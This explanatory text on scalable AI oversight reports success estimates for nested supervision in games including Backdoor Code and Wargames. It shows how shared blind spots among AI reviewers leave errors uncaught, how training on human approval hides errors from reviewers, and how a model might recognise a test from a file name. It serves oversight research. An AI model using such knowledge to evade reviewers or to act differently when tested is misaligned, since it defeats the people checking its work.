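The estimated chance of success was not close to a safe level in any of the four games. For an AI 400 points above the first supervisor, it was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames, and it fell further for larger gaps. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US limit for nuclear reactors of less than one core-damaging accident in 10,000 years of operation.

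The general conclusion is that dividing a dangerous gap into small steps does not make it safe unless each step already favours the supervisor. This is more useful than the percentages, which are not reliable forecasts. Many of the hidden backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and a model that describes an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out. The theory also treats a lost game as the end of the attempt, but a developer who noticed the failure could stop and try again.

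### Blind spots that several reviewers share

A review pipeline tolerates individual failures better than nested oversight does, because only one reviewer has to notice a fault. In nested oversight, one failure is enough to put an untrustworthy model in charge of overseeing the next. Extra AI reviewers are cheap, so a company might expect to catch nearly every fault by adding more of them.

That works only if the reviewers miss different errors. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 errors and each AI reviewer misses 20% of them. In the last column of the table, a shared blind spot makes every reviewer miss the same 100 errors, and their other misses are independent.

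| Number of AI reviewers | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 111 |
| 3 | 8 | 101 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 |

After the third reviewer, further copies catch almost no more errors. They also make the remaining errors look safer, because ten reviewers have now approved each one. A person who catches only half of all errors, but whose misses are unrelated to the AI reviewers', would find about 50 of the last 100. In this example, adding that person helps more than adding seven more AI reviewers, even though each AI reviewer is better on its own.

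Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers raised similar points 21.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. This is not a measure of shared mistakes, since two reviewers can raise the same correct point. But it does suggest that the models look in the same places, and so may overlook the same things. The three models came from three different companies, so using models from several developers may not be enough to prevent this. However, all three ran in the same software with the same limit on criticisms, which may have made their reviews more alike.

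The tests on research proposals show a shared error more directly. Many of the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question. A majority vote among them would have repeated this mistake, but removing the question helped.

Bowkis and colleagues list several reasons to expect shared errors in AI safety research. Copies of one model have the same weights, different models often learn from similar data, and models trained with the same reward model acquire its biases. Suppose ten papers by AI agents each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors were independent, all ten would be misleading about once in ten million times. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that undermines them, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least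 5%. A reviewer could check each paper carefully and still be far too confident in the set.

People provide a partly independent check, but training can weaken it. Training a model on human approval removes the behaviours that people notice and penalise, but leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model makes 200 errors, of which reviewers can see 100, and training reduces the visible ones to 10. The model now makes only 110 errors, but reviewers catch about 9% of them instead of half, although they are as skilled as before.

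AI agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test of whether a model is secretly scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model can tell from the file name that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might not think to check it.

Managers can measure part of the overlap in what two reviewers miss by planting errors and counting how many both miss. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 100 of 500 planted errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 20 of the same errors. With the shared blind spot from the table, both would miss about 56. A manager who finds 56 should spend the third AI reviewer's budget on a different kind of check instead, such as a human reviewer, a tool that runs the code or a reviewer who sees different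 information. Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger version for research, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Neither method tests for kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.
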